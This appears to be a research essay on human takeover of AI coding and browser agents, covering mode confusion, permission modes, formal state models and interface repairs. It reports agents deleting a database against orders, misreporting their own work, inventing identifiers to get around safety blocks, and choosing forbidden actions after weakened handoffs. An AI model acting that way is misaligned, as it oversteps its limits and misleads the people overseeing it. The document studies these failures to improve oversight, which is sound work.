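| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Pressure to create an account | 40.0% | 25.0% |

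Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped on 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their figures people did better on ten, equally well on four and worse on two. Only about 11 people faced each feature in each condition, so one person can change a result by nine percentage points.

The improvement doesn't necessarily mean people supervised well. Operator had paused to ask for confirmation on some of these pages when the researchers tested it alone, so the agent may account for part of the improvement. Participants also often ended a task as soon as Operator did something they didn't expect, which protected them even if they hadn't noticed the deception.

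People seem to have looked at less when they were supervising the agent. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight participants had to keep switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, so they often missed actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

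A person who takes over after watching like this may know what the agent last clicked but little about the rest of the page. The study did not test this, because participants watched recordings and never controlled the browser.

### What users believe about permissions

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the survey respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, while almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". The survey figure may be too high, since Sarter and Woods found that pilots could be unaware of gaps in their own knowledge.

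Of the 107 people who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. That doesn't prove that users aren't paying attention, since most requests may be harmless.

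*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents gradually wears down the skills and attention that oversight requires. The survey gives this some support, but all its answers are self-reports from volunteers. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often suggests at least some of them are still watching.

Refusing a request can also leave the user unsure what they have ruled out. One interviewee was using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals, but couldn't tell whether it had instead found an acceptable alternative. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate ways to reject a single action and to reject a whole approach.

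A user in this position could ask the agent what it had done, but 62.6% of survey respondents doubted that agents take the actions they claim to take. Even an accurate account can come too late. An agent from the coding company Replit deleted a company founder's database despite an order to change nothing, and reported only afterwards that it had acted without permission.

An agent can also receive false information. In one of Yan's episodes, Claude Code's software added a note to a tool's output, falsely stating that the user or a formatting program had changed some files. The note also included an instruction not to mention this to the user. A second agent working on the task treated the note as an attack and checked the files again. If that agent had trusted the note, it could have misled the user without inventing anything.

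## What does a formal model of an agent takeover look like?

Nobody seems to have published a formal mode-confusion analysis of an agent takeover, but it should be possible to build one because the harness is ordinary software and vendors document much of what it does. Rushby suggested basing a pilot's mental model on the manual and the displays, and the manuals for current agents describe several behaviors that a reasonable user could misunderstand.

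### What happens to work already under way

Feng and colleagues left open what should happen to an action in progress when a user steps in. Coding agents now have documented behavior for this case, but it differs between products and versions.

According to Anthropic in May 2026, pressing Esc in Claude Code interrupts the agent's turn, stopping the current response or tool call but keeping the work done so far. Background commands have their own controls. Anthropic's guide to these controls, *Interactive mode*, explains that users can move a long command to the background and keep talking to the agent while it runs. Claude Code also moves a command to the background automatically when it reaches its time limit. On the user's own computer, the command can then run indefinitely. This automatic move is an indirect mode change, and a user who expects the time limit to end the command will wrongly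 think it has stopped.

The effect of Ctrl+Enter depends on what the agent is doing. It always sends the user's queued messages immediately. If the agent is running a shell command, the command moves to the background and keeps running. If the agent is only writing a response, Ctrl+Enter interrupts it. In earlier versions, Ctrl+Enter interrupted the agent in both cases.

Queued messages can also restart an agent that the user has just stopped. When a user types a message while the agent is working, the message normally waits until the current tool calls finish. If the user presses Esc, Claude Code keeps the queued messages and sends them right away. Someone who presses Esc to stop the agent may therefore start it on a message they typed earlier. In Codex, users can press Tab to hold a message or command for the next turn, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*.

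Until March 2026, interrupting OpenAI's Codex agent also ended its background commands. The developer who changed this, friel-openai (2026), called the old behaviour surprising for people running a local web server or a program that watches files for changes, in *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop*. Background commands now survive an interruption, and users end them with a separate command, "/stop". A line at the bottom of the screen shows how many are running. The new behaviour is sensible, but it contradicts the mental model of anyone who had learned that interrupting stops everything.

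Programs connected to Codex can distinguish a requested interruption from a completed one. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes a request to cancel the turn, followed by a separate message when the turn has ended. ISA-88 makes the same distinction with its "holding" and "held" states.

### Permission modes that change during a session

Claude Code used to ask before most actions, but sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode unless the user's settings specify another. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several ways in which the mode can change later:

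- If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user instead. When the user approves the action in question, auto mode resumes.
- In plan mode, the agent proposes changes without making them. Approving the plan switches the session to another mode, and the agent starts editing.
- An administrator can disable auto mode while a session is running.

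The first of these is easy to misread, because a user who approves one action also won't be asked about the next. A similar mistake is possible in plan mode. Shift+Tab normally moves to the next permission mode, but when a plan is waiting for approval, it approves the plan. A user who only wants to leave plan mode could start the edits by accident, so Anthropic advises pressing Esc first.

The status bar shows the active mode, so users can see these changes if they look. If a user switches modes while the reviewer is still deciding, and the new mode would not have triggered that review, Claude Code discards the verdict and normally asks the user.

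In Codex, by contrast, a permission setting stays in force until the user changes it, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*.

### Taking over a browser or desktop

Browser agents let the user take direct control. Gemini in Chrome, for example, has one button to take over a task and another to give it back, but Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* does not explain what happens to a click or form submission already under way.

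It does describe two buttons called "Stop". When a task comes from Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer tasks, the button in Chrome's side panel stops only the browsing. Spark may then continue in a remote browser or with a different tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press "Stop" in Spark's own text box.

In ChatGPT Work, users take over the cloud browser by following a link. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent asks the user to take over when it gets stuck, and users can also ask for the link themselves. The help page has no rule for actions already under way or for handing control back.

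Products also differ in how much the agent learns about what the person did:

| Product | What the agent learns about the person's actions |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Shell commands that the person types into Claude Code, with their output |
| Bytebot, during a takeover | Every click and keystroke, with screenshots |
| Bytebot, through its separate Desktop tab | Nothing |
| ChatGPT agent (discontinued) | No screenshots during the takeover |
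| Gemini in Chrome and ChatGPT Work | Not documented for takeovers |

Bytebot is an agent that operates a desktop computer. Bytebot's *Takeover Mode* warns users not to enter anything during a takeover that they don't want captured. Users can also reach the desktop through the Desktop tab, which is meant for logging in and installing programs. The same click is recorded during a takeover but not in the Desktop tab, so the two are different modes in the sense used here.

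The products also differ in what happens when the user leaves. A ChatGPT Work task can continue after the user closes the computer, and Spark may move an unfinished task to a remote browser. Exiting Claude Code ends its background commands, but Anthropic's *Agent view* describes a way to leave a session and keep it running. In Bytebot, a task gets stuck in takeover mode if the user leaves its page without releasing control.

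### A model with four variables

The model below is an illustration, small enough to check by hand. It does not describe any particular product. Like Rushby's autopilot, it has a few variables and a list of events that change them:

| Variable | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Agent or human | Who may start the next action |
| Call | None or running | Whether a tool call is under way |
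| Permission | Ask or auto | Whether the agent needs approval for each call |
| View | Fresh or stale | Whether the agent has seen the person's latest changes |

These values have 16 possible combinations. The session starts with the agent in control, no call running, permission set to "ask", and a fresh view.

| Event | When it can happen | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| START | The agent is in control and no call is running | Call becomes running |
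| FINISH | A call is running | Call becomes none |
| TAKEOVER | The agent is in control | Holder becomes human |
| HANDBACK | The human is in control | Holder becomes agent |
| SET AUTO or SET ASK | At any time | Permission changes |
| EDIT | The human is in control | View becomes stale |
| LOOK | The agent is in control | View becomes fresh |

When permission is set to ask, START means the user has approved the call. The language model appears only as a source of START and LOOK events. TAKEOVER does not affect a running call, as in the online shop.

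All 16 combinations are reachable.

### In control while a command is still running

Suppose the user believes that being in control means nothing else is acting. The design matches this belief if the following condition holds in every reachable state:

if holder = human, then call = none.

Two events are enough to break it:

| Event | Holder | Call | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of session | Agent | None | Yes |
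| START | Agent | Running | Yes |
| TAKEOVER | Human | Running | No |

This happened to the shop owner. Heymann and Degani call it an error state, because the user's model is in a state where nothing is acting while the machine is in one where something is. It can also be a restricting state if the interface announces when the call finishes, because the user then sees an event that isn't in their model.

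One possible repair, based on ISA-88's "holding" state, is to give Holder a third value, "stopping". If the person takes over during a call, the session enters this state and the banner reads "Stopping: one action is still running". The person gains control and can start editing only when the call finishes. If no call is running, TAKEOVER gives the person control at once.

The repaired design has 24 combinations of values, of which 16 are reachable. The condition holds in all of them.

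### A call that never ends

The repair works only if the call eventually finishes, but the model allows START and TAKEOVER with no FINISH afterwards, which leaves the person waiting forever. Checking the original condition cannot reveal this, because a session that stays in "stopping" never enters a forbidden state.

Such calls are common. The web servers and file watchers that prompted OpenAI's change to Codex are supposed to run until somebody stops them. A person who takes over may well want a server to keep running, so a real interface would need to list it and let the person choose whether to stop it.

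The harness may also keep treating a call as running after it has ended. *Bug*, a user's report on Google's developer forum, describes finished commands that a coding agent's software still listed as running more than six hours later. The agent would check on a finished command for five to ten minutes, until the user cancelled. A "stopping" banner based on that list would never clear. The opposite error is also possible. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* warned that on iPhones and iPads a task might appear paused after the user had approved an action.

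The search can detect the problem if the analyst also requires that the person have a command that leads directly to control in every "stopping" state. The repaired design fails this requirement after START and TAKEOVER. Adding a CANCEL command fixes the design, provided that the harness carries out the command itself and doesn't pass it to the language model as a request.

CANCEL creates a new problem because it ends a call without showing the user what the call has already done. A cancelled script may have changed some of the prices, and a cancelled order may already have gone through. A user who thinks "cancelled" means "didn't happen" may be in an error state. The 737's altitude dial had a similar fault, because the pilot's model had one label for an action with different possible results.

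If the outcome isn't available to the harness, no display can show it to the user. The design can instead give call a third value, "unknown", which lasts until the person has checked what happened. After an interruption, Codex warns its language model that any aborted commands "may have partially executed" and tells it to verify the current state before retrying. The person who takes over needs the same warning, which leaves them uncertain about the outcome but not confused.

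### Does taking over restore asking?

A user who steps in because the agent made a mistake may expect it to be more cautious afterwards. In this user's mental model, TAKEOVER sets permission back to ask. Another user may expect the setting to stay the same, as it does in Codex. Both beliefs are reasonable, and users can't tell from the help pages for Gemini in Chrome and ChatGPT Work which is correct for those products.

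The table follows both users through the same three events, in a design that keeps the permission setting and in one that resets it at takeover:

| Event | Setting if the design keeps it | Setting if the design resets it | First user expects | Second user expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of session | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| SET AUTO | Auto | Auto | Auto | Auto |
| TAKEOVER | Auto | Ask | Ask | Auto |
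| HANDBACK | Auto | Ask | Ask | Auto |

The mismatch begins at TAKEOVER but does no harm until HANDBACK, when the agent can start new calls again. A design that keeps the setting surprises the first user, while one that resets it surprises the second. Leveson and Palmer's remedy for the MD-88 similarly moved the surprise to a different situation.

Both mismatches are error states, and both are also restricting and augmenting states. When the design keeps the setting, the first user sees a call start without a request for approval. The state is restricting because the user's model does not allow that call, and augmenting because the user expects a request that never comes. In the other design, the second user sees a request that their model does not allow, and expects the call to start without one, which never happens.

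Both cases have the same formal classification, but their consequences differ. The first user's agent may do something without permission. The second user may leave the agent to work overnight and come back to find it waiting for approval of its first step.

A better repair is to name the mode on the handback button, for instance "Hand back: the agent will ask first" or "Hand back: the agent won't ask". In the formal model, HANDBACK becomes two events that the user can tell apart. Whichever mode users believe is set, they learn the actual one just before it matters and can change it.

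The search would find no error in this design if the model treated reading the label and pressing the button as a single step. Rushby's model of the forgetful pilot used the same simplification, which was enough to hide the original MD-88 incident. Here, an administrator might disable auto mode after the user reads the label but before the press takes effect. The harness should return control to the agent only in the mode the user saw. If that mode is no longer available, the harness should keep the user in control and show a new label.

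Users may also stop reading the button's label if it nearly always names the same mode, much as Javaux's pilots forgot conditions that were almost always true.

Even a user who correctly expects the agent to ask may approve something harmful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated agent. One group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In that group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked. People who had to approve each action blocked about 20 percentage points more of the unrequested actions. The button can correct a user's belief about whether the agent will ask, but it can't ensure that the user will answer carefully.

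### Acting on an old view

The third surprise concerns a user who corrects something, hands back control and expects the agent to know about the correction. The corresponding condition is that whenever START occurs, view = fresh. It takes four events to break:

| Event | Holder | Agent's view | What the user believes about the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKEOVER | Human | Fresh | Fresh |
| EDIT | Human | Stale | The agent will catch up when it resumes |
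| HANDBACK | Agent | Stale | Fresh |
| START | Agent | Stale | Fresh |

The composite model enters an error state at HANDBACK if the analyst's task specification treats fresh and stale as separate classes. Otherwise, the user's model matches the machine in every state and the check passes. The agent might still look before it acts, but the design doesn't require it to.

A user who knows the agent's view is stale is not confused, but the agent could still overwrite the user's correction. The condition on START is therefore useful as an ordinary safety rule, whatever the user believes.

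The discontinued ChatGPT agent shows how this could arise. According to OpenAI, after a takeover without screenshots, the agent tried to continue from the earlier state of the task. OpenAI acknowledged that resuming sometimes failed, and that the agent might then have to restart the run or ask the user again. OpenAI does not say on its help page whether the agent took a new screenshot before its next action.

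The obvious repair is to make the agent refresh its view before it can start another call. With this change, HANDBACK sets view to fresh in the model, and the condition holds in every reachable state.

That result depends on treating the agent's view as a single value, but a new screenshot would show only one of the pages that the shop owner corrected. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use professional software, includes tests in which a human expert takes over, corrects an error and hands back control. The agent then continues from the updated environment, which it sees through screen captures and system signals. This works for a visible correction to a drawing, but a screen capture can miss changes elsewhere.

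An analyst can split the variable `view` into two, one for the current screen and one for everything else the person has changed. The repaired design then fails after the sequence TAKEOVER, an edit on another page, HANDBACK and START. As in Rushby's work on the 737, the search could find the surprise only after the model included the detail that caused it.

To fix this, the agent needs a record of the person's changes. Bytebot keeps one by logging everything, but people often type passwords during a takeover. A record of which items changed that omits the contents of password and payment fields would capture the shop owner's price changes and expose less. It would still miss changes the person makes where the harness can't observe them, such as correcting a price from a phone.

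Claude Code gets part of this record automatically. When a user types a shell command into it, the command and its output enter the conversation, and by default the agent responds to them. But these commands usually run outside the sandbox, the restricted environment that limits what the agent's commands can access. OpenAI describes a similar exception for user commands in Codex. An agent that repeats a user's command may therefore get a different result.

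### Checking the repairs together

Each repair so far has passed on its own, but Rushby's experience with the MD-88 is a reason to check them in combination. The combined design has these rules:

- TAKEOVER during a call leads to "stopping", which ends when the call finishes or the person cancels it.
- CANCEL gives the person control, sets call to unknown and makes the agent's view stale.
- The person has to check the outcome of a cancelled call before handing back control.
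- HANDBACK applies the permission mode named on the button and gives the agent a record of what the person changed and found.

The variables now have 36 possible combinations, but only 12 are reachable. The agent is never in control with a stale view, and the person is never in control while a call is running. In every "stopping" state, the person can cancel.

The design still has a fault that this model cannot represent, because it allows only one call at a time. Real agents can have several commands running at once. If the model allows two, the search finds another error trace:

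| Event | Holder | Calls running |
|---|---|---|
| START | Agent | 1 |
| START | Agent | 2 |
| TAKEOVER | Stopping | 2 |
| FINISH | Human | 1 |

When several calls are running, the first to finish ends the "stopping" state, and the person is again in control while other calls are still running. The harness has to wait for the last call to finish, and CANCEL has to apply to all the running calls. A programmer could easily miss this problem while testing the interface with one command at a time.

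## Which agent failures would such a model catch, and which would it miss?

The search found the problem with two running calls only after the takeover model allowed a second call. Most reported failures pose the same difficulty because they involve software that the four-variable model leaves out, such as rule files and saved histories. Yan's 30 coding-agent episodes are a useful test because, for each one, Yan compares the limit a user relied on with what the software enforced. Nobody seems to have run a formal search on these episodes, but we can work out what a search would need to find each of Yan's four kinds of gap.

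### Rules that only one tool loads

In Yan's largest group of cases, users couldn't see what a control covered. In one of them, Claude Code loaded a folder's safety rules only when it opened files with one particular tool. Yan reports that a corrupted file reached version control and backups before anyone noticed.

To find this, an analyst needs a variable for whether the rules are loaded, and separate events for the two ways of reaching a file:

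| Event | Effect on the machine | What the user believes |
|---|---|---|
| Session starts | Rules are not loaded | The rules apply |
| Agent opens a file with the file tool | Rules become loaded | The rules apply |
| Agent edits a file with a shell command | The file changes, but the rules stay as they were | The rules apply |

The user expects the rules to be loaded whenever the agent edits a file in the folder. A shell edit at the start of the session violates that expectation in one step, because it doesn't load the rules. But if the analyst had modeled all edits as a single event that always loads the rules, the search would have found no violation. The machine model therefore has to record which component enforces each rule and which actions bypass it.

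Yan also sorts the episodes by the stage at which the limit failed. Each stage calls for a different addition to the takeover model:

| Stage | Example | What the machine model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The folder's rules never loaded | What loads each set of rules |
| Permission | The software listed rules against dangerous commands but did not consult them | The path from a command to the rule check |
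| Interface | A tool's own note looked like an attack | The source of each message |
| Execution | When a command to move files failed, the agent deleted them instead | What can follow a failed command |
| Saved state | An old snapshot restored settings that the user had filtered out | Stored copies, and when the software reloads them |
| Recovery | A resumed task showed an older history as current | Separate variables for the displayed and saved histories |

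The last column is easy to fill in after an incident, as it was for the MD-88. A fairer test would be to build the formal model from one release's manual and code, write down its predictions, and compare them with incidents users report later.

### Ignored instructions, broken controls and unlisted abilities

The Gemini CLI user who asked to see old notes before the agent deleted them was relying on a written instruction, which an agent can disobey. If the analyst makes showing the notes a condition for deleting them, the modelled agent always obeys and the search can't find this failure. The formal model has to let the agent delete the notes whether or not it has shown them.

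*Lean4Agent* (2026), by contrast, assumes that each language-model step in an agent's workflow can produce what it is supposed to if it has what it needs, and checks whether the steps fit together. This can reveal a missing step, but not an ignored instruction.

In the case of the 14 rules against dangerous commands, the user expected a listed rule to block a matching command, as documented. If the machine model were also based on the documentation, the search would find no mismatch. Only a model built from the code could show that the software did not check shell commands against the rules. Building one may take a lot of work. A contributor reproduced the fault, but Yan did not locate it in the source code.

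Checking formal models against code seems to help. *Specula* (2026) describes a system that writes formal models of software and tests whether they match how the software behaves. The system found 62 bugs and raised no false alarms. Two simpler systems without this test found two and three bugs, and raised seven false alarms between them because their models left out details of the code that made the reported errors impossible.

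*Stop Means Stop* (2026) applies formal methods to the part of an agent framework that stops and approves actions. These methods revealed two defects that ordinary testing had missed. In one, if a rejection arrived after the software had released an action, the software recorded the action as both released and rejected. A user who saw only the rejection could wrongly believe that the action had never run.

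A capability that nobody has noticed is harder to find, because a search can only check events that someone has listed. For example, programmers use a file called .gitignore to list files that version control should ignore, and *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that a user who thinks a coding agent can't read those files may accidentally send sensitive data to an outside company.

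An analyst could copy the list of tools from the harness, but a single tool that runs shell commands can do almost anything the computer can. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes filling in part of the list with a program that examines the scripts in a skill (a package of instructions and code for an agent) and, without running them, works out every kind of effect they could have. This would catch a script that can send data over the internet. It would not have caught the user's email address ending up in code records, because the address was in the text given to the language model.

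### An agent that might do anything

A search can track the harness's modes because they are stored in variables, but no variable holds the language model's current plan. Even if an agent writes out a plan, its next request depends on its whole history and may not follow that plan. The harness also doesn't record how the agent has interpreted the task, such as whether it takes "Update the prices" to include products that are on sale.

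The harness has the text it sends to the language model, but no information about which parts will influence the next request. The text also has far too many possible values to search. Language models produce text in short pieces called tokens, typically from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Ten tokens can therefore form about 10<sup>50</sup> sequences, and an agent's history can contain many thousands of tokens.

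Like the takeover model, Metere's analysis avoids this problem by leaving out everything inside the language model. It treats the language model as an adversary that can request any tool call at any time, and assumes only that the harness can intercept every request. This keeps the search sound for the harness, because

what a real session can do ⊆ what the harness allows an unrestricted agent to do.

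If nothing on the right breaks a condition, nothing on the left can either. Rushby used the same argument when he left altitudes and speeds out of the MD-88 model. For the same reason, a proof about the harness remains valid when the company replaces the language model but keeps the harness the same.

The argument fails if actions can bypass the harness. In the online shop, the harness intercepts the call that starts the script, but not the 3,000 price changes the script makes. The analyst has to model the script separately, as Metere does with the scripts in a skill.

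The drawback of an unrestricted agent is that it breaks almost any condition about intent. If the analyst requires that the agent never redesign the product page, but the harness permits that action, the search returns an error trace in which the agent does it. The same happens if the analyst requires the agent to use the right column of the spreadsheet or respect the owner's corrections. These traces are possible, but they would be the same for a careful agent and a reckless one, and an analyst who wants to know what the agent is likely to do will find that most of them are false alarms.

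An unrestricted agent can also do nothing, so the search can't show that it will ever finish updating the prices. Metere acknowledges that his three methods do not cover an agent's refusal to act. An analyst needs evidence from actual sessions to judge what an agent will probably do.

### What researchers verify today

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. The studies mostly model the agent's plans, its tool calls, or the graph of steps in a workflow, and some include points at which a person must approve an action. The survey describes no study that models what the user believes about the agent, and none of its categories covers this. However, the survey is incomplete. When the researchers repeated their search, they found 11 relevant studies they had missed.

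*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) shows how this work typically represents people. The program extracts a workflow graph from an agent's code, with nodes for language-model steps, tools and people. To check that a person must approve a dangerous action, it removes the human nodes and looks for a path that still reaches the tool that performs the action. If it finds one, it prints the path, much like an error trace.

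Xavier and colleagues tested the program on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, some with deliberate faults. It found structural defects in five, such as an email draft that never reached the sending step, and found that ten had no human approval step. However, in one framework it recognises a human step only if the step's name contains "human". It can check a graph of 5,000 nodes in about a tenth of a second.

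This check passes whenever the person is on the path, even if they misunderstand what they are approving. If a Claude Code user presses Shift+Tab to leave plan mode and accidentally approves the plan, that would count as a successful human approval. Xavier and colleagues also treat every branch in a workflow as possible and have not measured how many false alarms this causes.

*VeriPlan* (2025) checks an agent's plan against constraints that the user has stated, so it can detect a plan the user wouldn't want, but it doesn't represent what the user thinks the agent is doing.

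*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) traces some current agent verification back to older programs such as MCMAS, which check what each participant in a system knows. In this kind of logic, a person knows something if it is true in every state that looks the same to them as the current one. The shop owner doesn't know whether a script is running, because the banner looks the same either way. MCMAS could therefore help find displays that show too little. But knowledge in this sense is always true, so finding mode confusion would still require a separate model of the user's beliefs, which may be false.

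In the survey, Dantas and colleagues also rated the evidence for nine main claims and gave seven the lowest rating, mostly because each rested on one or two studies in narrow settings. Verified systems typically handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a software task can take more than 100. The takeover model avoids this limit because it has only a few dozen states, however long the session lasts.

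In one study in the survey, monitoring software blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents built on two fairly small language models. In most settings, though, the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. They often invented user identifiers to get around a block. A formal model would miss these workarounds if it assumed that an agent stops seeking a result once the user refuses its request.

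### Requirements that weaken in a handoff

Long tasks often pass from one agent to another through a written summary. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety requirements survive such handoffs. In each of 1,296 trials, a language model correctly identified a requirement that had to be met before an action was allowed, such as a security review before sharing a document. A second step produced the handoff, and a language model, called separately, then chose an action without seeing the full policy.

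The researchers varied how the handoff was written:

| Type of handoff | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement stated directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened, but with its structure preserved | 27.8% | 0% |
| Requirement folded into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Unresolved approval left to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Shortened over several simulated stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |

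The handoff often still mentioned the problem. In one example, it described the missing security approval as a formality that shouldn't delay the deadline, and the next agent acknowledged the approval was missing but chose to send the document anyway.

Sun and colleagues then gave 64 handoffs, nearly all of them weakened, to two language models. Without repairs, the models chose the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. This fell to zero when the handoffs again stated that the action was blocked, what was missing, who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. Instructing the models to check for authorisation cut the rate to 1.6%, but the handoffs were still as misleading as before. Checking only the agent's final action would therefore have missed the misleading handoffs.

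These percentages don't measure how often requirements disappear in everyday use. The tasks were artificial, and the researchers chose types of handoff that might weaken a requirement. They also instructed the receiving model to proceed despite mere caveats, which probably increased the number of forbidden actions. Results varied widely between models. One configuration of GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action in the main trials, while a DeepSeek configuration chose one in 58.3% of them.

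The experiment bears only partly on summaries written for a person who takes over. A language model that turns a requirement into a suggestion could mislead any reader, so the result is a reason for concern. But every summary in the experiment went to another language model. A person might know the company's rules and ask about a missing approval, or skim the summary and not notice that the approval is missing. An agent might also write differently for a person. Measuring the risk would require giving such summaries to people and asking what they thought they were allowed to do.

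A formal search can track the "blocked until approved" requirement through a handoff if the harness stores it as a variable and enforces it. If the requirement exists only in a summary, the formal model has to include the possibility that it will be ignored.

### Keeping up with new releases

Coding agents change often enough that a correct machine model can soon be out of date. For example, when Codex began letting background commands keep running after an interruption, any model of the earlier version became wrong. Engineers can check for such changes automatically. *Stop Means Stop* describes a test that feeds the same random sequences of events to the software and its formal model, then compares them after every step. *AgentRFC* (2026) takes error traces from a formal model and replays them on the running software to see whether the errors occur there.

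Another option is to learn the machine model from the software. Bolton and Ebrahimi (2014), in *An Approach to Generating Human-Computer Interfaces from Task Models*, explain an algorithm called L\*, which others have used to generate small interface designs that give the user full control. Applied to a harness, it would work like this:

1. The algorithm proposes sequences of events, and a "teacher" reports whether the harness allows each one.
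2. When it has enough answers, the algorithm builds a state machine that fits them.
3. An "oracle" looks for a sequence on which the state machine and the harness differ. If it finds one, the algorithm adds it to the evidence and returns to the first step.

Suppose the first state machine tracks only whether the agent or the person is in control. It would allow START followed by another START, but a harness that runs one call at a time would not. The oracle returns this sequence, and the algorithm adds a state for a running call.

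*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) argues that L\* is impractical for a live agent because nobody can query a working website thousands of times. An engineer could avoid this problem by testing only the harness, with a script in place of the language model and dummy tools that finish on command. The oracle would still be a weak point because, without a perfect description of the harness to compare against, it would have to rely on a large number of tests.

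L\* also requires the same sequence to get the same answer every time, which timing faults can prevent. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports a test of the stop function that failed once in ten grouped runs, with no cause found. It recommends thirty repeats of the tests most prone to such faults.

Learning from logs requires no queries. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds state machines from 12 public sets of agent records, each with only 6 to 42 kinds of action. *ATLAS* (2026) first has a language model group similar steps, then learns the probability of moving from one group to another. These probabilities could help with questions about intent, where an unrestricted agent produces too many false alarms.

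But logs show only what has happened. If no recorded user took over while two calls were running, a model learned from the logs will lack that transition, whether the harness forbids it or it just hasn't come up. Javaux's pilots similarly forgot conditions that rarely made a difference. A state machine learned from ordinary sessions might therefore be more useful as a rough guess at an experienced user's mental model than as a model of the machine. An analyst could compare it with a machine model built from the code, and the mismatches would be situations the user had rarely or never seen.

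Some problems will still appear only during use, so several researchers propose monitoring agents as they run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) introduces a language for rules about the procedure an agent must follow. *AgentGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that updates a probabilistic model of the agent during the session and uses it to estimate risks such as failure. Either approach could detect that an agent had started a call without approval, but not that the user had expected to be asked.

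A monitor could look for mode confusion by running a plausible mental model alongside the session and raising an alert when the two diverge. Like Lyu's program for pilots, it couldn't observe what the particular user believes, so it would give the same alert to a user who knew the script was still running as to one who didn't.

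## How would agent interfaces have to change?

A monitor has to guess what the user believes, but a display can show everyone that the script is still running. When the shop owner clicks "Take over", a panel with three lines could replace the banner "You are in control":

| What the panel shows | In the online shop | Mistake it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds control | "Stopping", then "You" | Correcting prices while the script can still overwrite them | The owner may have to wait |
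| What is still running | "Price script, started 4 minutes ago" | Assuming that a takeover stops everything | A busy session could have a long list |
| Which permission mode applies | "After you hand back, the agent will ask first" | Expecting the wrong mode after the handback | One more line to read, which may seldom change |

### Whose record the panel should use

The panel should draw on the harness's record, because agents often describe their work inaccurately. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by claiming that a test or an upload had succeeded. Among agents that run in a terminal, the figure was 26.7%. The overall share grew between February 2025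 and April 2026, even though developers corrected their agents less often.

The study counts only episodes in which a developer objected, so it doesn't show that agents misreport a fifth of what they do. A language model picked out and labelled the episodes, although human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

The harness's record can be wrong too, like the one that still listed finished commands as running six hours later. So the panel should show when the harness last confirmed that each item was running. The harness has no record of which products the script has changed unless the script reports its progress. Adding progress reports to a tool takes extra work, and many existing programs don't have them.

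Yan derived three design requirements from the 30 coding-agent episodes and offers them as ideas to test. The first is to show where a permission applies: which component enforces the limit, which actions it covers and for how long, and what can switch it off or bypass it. For the folder rules that only one tool loaded, a label might read "Not active for shell commands". Written instructions should look different from rules that software enforces.

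The agent's access through passwords and tokens needs the same treatment. Wang and colleagues report that the agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds used an access token meant for managing domain names. The token also allowed deletions, but nothing had made this obvious.

Such labels are accurate only if the information behind them is. Gemini CLI, for example, listed rules as active that it didn't enforce. Yan proposes showing a record that the check actually ran, and using a safe default when the software can't confirm that it did. This could take a lot of work, because developers would have to trace every route by which an agent can act.

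### Stopping, stopped and undone

An agent interface could show whether a takeover is in progress or complete. *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026) describes an experiment with such a display. When the experimenter clicks a button to switch an avatar between live and recorded movements, the experimenter's screen changes from "System Ready" to "Takeover in progress..." and, once the switch is complete, to "Takeover Start". For an agent interface, "Takeover complete" would be a clearer final message.

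Interrupting an agent takes time even when the software works well. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that checks for an interruption at six points in each cycle of its loop. OpenDev also groups each command with any programs the command has started, so that it can end them together. Otherwise, a program might keep running after the command that started it had stopped.

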